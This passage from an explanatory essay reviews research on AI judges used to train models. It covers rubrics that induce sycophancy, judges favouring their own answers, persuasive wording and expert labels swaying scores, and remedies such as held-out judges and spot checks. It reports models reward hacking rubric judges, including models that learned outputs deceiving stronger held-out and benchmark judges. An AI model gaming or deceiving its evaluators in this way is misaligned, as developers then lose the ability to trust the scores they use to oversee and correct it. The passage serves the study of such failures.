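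This uniformity can make drift worse. In the earlier example, where 70% of raters held values P, training at β = 5 made 92% of answers P-styled. If the developer replaced all the raters with one AI judge that picks the P-styled answer 80% of the time, the share would rise to 99.9%, because there would no longer be a minority of raters who usually prefer the other answer.

A model may also learn about a judge's values from published constitutions and rubrics. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 suggest that a model's beliefs about its grader can affect how the model behaves. But a model can also learn what a judge rewards through trial and error in training, without any document. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the AI judge scored about 128,000 answers per training run, roughly three-quarters the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF.

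Developers can use the same unlimited access to test a judge. They could have it score ten versions of one memo, each written in a different moral vocabulary, and compare the results within minutes. This would be slow and expensive with human raters.

### When a rubric rewards a virtue

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant instructions to a judge can make a model sycophantic. They started with 3,602 values and groups of values from Anthropic's *Values in the Wild*. Claude 4 Sonnet estimated how likely each one was to make a model more sycophantic if a judge gave it too much weight. Of these, 2,072 scored at least 3 out of 5, including "helpfulness", which scored 4.

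The researchers took the 200 values that best combined high risk with frequent use. For each value, Claude read 20 pairs of answers, one sycophantic and one appropriate, and predicted which answer a judge who strongly prioritised that value would prefer. From the 50 values that most favoured sycophantic answers, the researchers chose 20 on different themes, including supportiveness, empathy, social harmony and courtesy.

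Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposing rubric, and the one for social harmony rewarded a willingness to disagree and correct.

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, for 1,000 steps with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers with a different rubric for each copy.

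The copies trained on rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test messages on average, compared with 36.93% for copies trained on the opposing rubrics and 37.89% for a copy trained with a neutral judge. The difference between the emphasising and opposing rubrics was 2.95 percentage points. It was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The difference was still growing, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, so longer training might have increased it further.

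The researchers had deliberately searched for values likely to cause this problem. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising some, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as clinical precision, reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens.

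It also shows how an evaluator's values can lead a model to agree with somebody else. The judge had no opinion of its own, but its rubric rewarded support for whoever was asking. Strictly speaking, the model didn't exploit the judge's values, because the judge was supposed to score harmony, just as the hospice volunteers were supposed to score fit with the charity's ethos. The mistake was using a harmony rubric to measure whether advice was good.

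### Do judges favour answers like their own?

There is little direct evidence on whether an AI judge prefers answers that express its own moral values when the facts are the same. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* leaves open how much a judge's beliefs affect its comparisons. Researchers know more about self-preference, where a judge favours answers written by itself or by models from the same family.

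In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed the same answer. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by margins ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

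Removing the rubric made almost no difference, and showing the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias. The judges were probably responding to features of the answers, such as style or formatting, rather than to the names. About an eighth of the 1.22 places could be a side effect of the method, because every other judge also moved its own answer up, which pushed the rest down. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the rankings show that judges placed their own answers higher than other judges did, but not which judges were right.

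*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges' scores with human ones. Trained annotators scored 5,364 answers from nine older models on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than other answers that the annotators had rated equally good, and they also favoured answers from their own model families. Two earlier Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

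AI judges can favour their own answers even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 12 judges yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained no commas. On these criteria, the bias was small and statistically significant for only two judges. On coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own incorrect answers as those of unrelated models. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5's mistakes were harder to spot, but a large gap remained on most comparisons of similar difficulty. GPT-5 favoured itself even though it was the most accurate judge on these tests, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

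GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100 on a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. This estimate is less certain because the standard was a majority vote of five AI judges. Across the judges, self-preference was stronger on communication criteria than on accuracy criteria.

These studies don't show that shared values cause self-preference, since models from one family also share habits of phrasing and layout. But whatever the cause, if a developer trains a model using a judge from the same family, familiar features could earn approval whether or not they improve the answer.

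### Can wording sway a judge?

Persuasive wording can raise an AI judge's score for an answer that is plainly wrong. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 AI judges score incorrect maths solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive language. One of the seven kinds of persuasion linked the solution to the judge's own role or values. Across four judges and six problem sets, it raised the average score in 20 of the 24 pairings of judge and problem set, by an average of 2.33% in those 20.

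This meets the three conditions for exploitation: the added language expressed values the judge was supposed to have, it raised approval, and it did not affect whether the maths was right. Length alone can't explain the result, because appeals to pity also added text but raised scores in only 7 of 24 cases.

The effect was small, at less than a tenth of a point on a typical score of 3.5. Strong optimisation could still make such language common if it reliably earned even a slightly higher score. Larger judges weren't much more resistant, and warning the judges about persuasion helped only partly. But the appeals were more blatant than the sentence about a child's dinner in the bus memo, and the judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might resist them better.

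AI judges can also defer to an endorsement, as First Liberty's investors did. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, 2025) added labels to pairs of answers and found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person or an AI. The judges' explanations didn't reveal the labels' influence.

Letting a judge gather its own evidence may not prevent this. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 records had transferred correctly. It still failed the work after a false warning attributed to an expert, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99.

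Filtering out obviously persuasive language could miss much of the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared 41 ways of writing explanations for AI judges that assess answers about images. The amount of overt rhetoric in an explanation didn't predict how badly it misled the judges.

The substance of an argument does still influence AI judges. In the 2026 study *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, AI advocates argued legal disputes before AI judges. Advocates that received the arguments from the original case beat those that didn't in all eight match-ups, though the effect was small.

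### Which remedies have researchers tested?

When Pombal and colleagues combined the votes of judges from five model families, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or improved, but some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than their diversity. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) labels political answers in a similar way, by majority vote of three models developed in China, the EU and the US.

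A panel of AI judges can't cancel out a preference that most of them share. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen leaned towards love and relationships even more than those built on Gemma. Two of the three judges on a panel of Gemma, Qwen and Llama would therefore share that preference, and it could decide a majority vote.

Another remedy is to write rubrics that specify the evidence an answer needs rather than a virtue it should show. A rubric that rewards a memo for "showing concern for residents" would favour the warm bus memo, while one that requires a correct yearly cost would fail both memos. Pombal and colleagues' results partly support this, since the more verifiable criteria in their medical test produced relatively little self-preference. They didn't compare the two kinds of rubric on answers that differed only in moral language, which would be a more direct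 test.

A precise rubric can also leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on a rubric. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. With a stronger judge in training, the model got credit for fewer criteria it hadn't met, but this couldn't make up for what the rubric had missed. Likewise, a bus-memo rubric that checked only the total cost could reward a memo that never mentioned who would pay.

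Developers can detect some of these failures with a held-out judge, which scores the model's answers but plays no part in its training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family scored the model every 20 training steps. The training judge's scores kept rising, while the held-out judge's scores peaked and then fell, which gives a developer a reason to stop training. The held-out judge cost 20 times as much, so the researchers could afford it only for occasional checks. They also propose hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step so the model can't rely on a fixed set of criteria.

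Held-out judges can be fooled too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to write outputs that deceived both a stronger held-out judge and the judge of a public benchmark. The smaller judges used in training had themselves been trained on the stronger judge's scores and reasoning, so they may have shared its weaknesses. That doesn't explain why the benchmark's judge, a model from a different series, was also deceived.

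A developer can test a detection method by deliberately giving a judge a known bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for this. The paper lists sycophancy, self-praise and excessive length as typical ways for models to exploit judges that follow rubrics. A developer could similarly give a judge a preference for moral seriousness and see whether their checks catch it.

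Human spot checks are the remedy with the least direct evidence. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores to measure judges' bias, but they didn't test whether occasional human checks during training would reduce it. Careful checkers can find common defects in a small sample. If 5% of approved memos contain a serious error, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the checkers notice only half the errors they see, the chance falls to 78%.

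Who does the spot checks also matters. If the AI judge learned from people like the food-bank volunteer to favor warm memos, she could miss the same errors it does.
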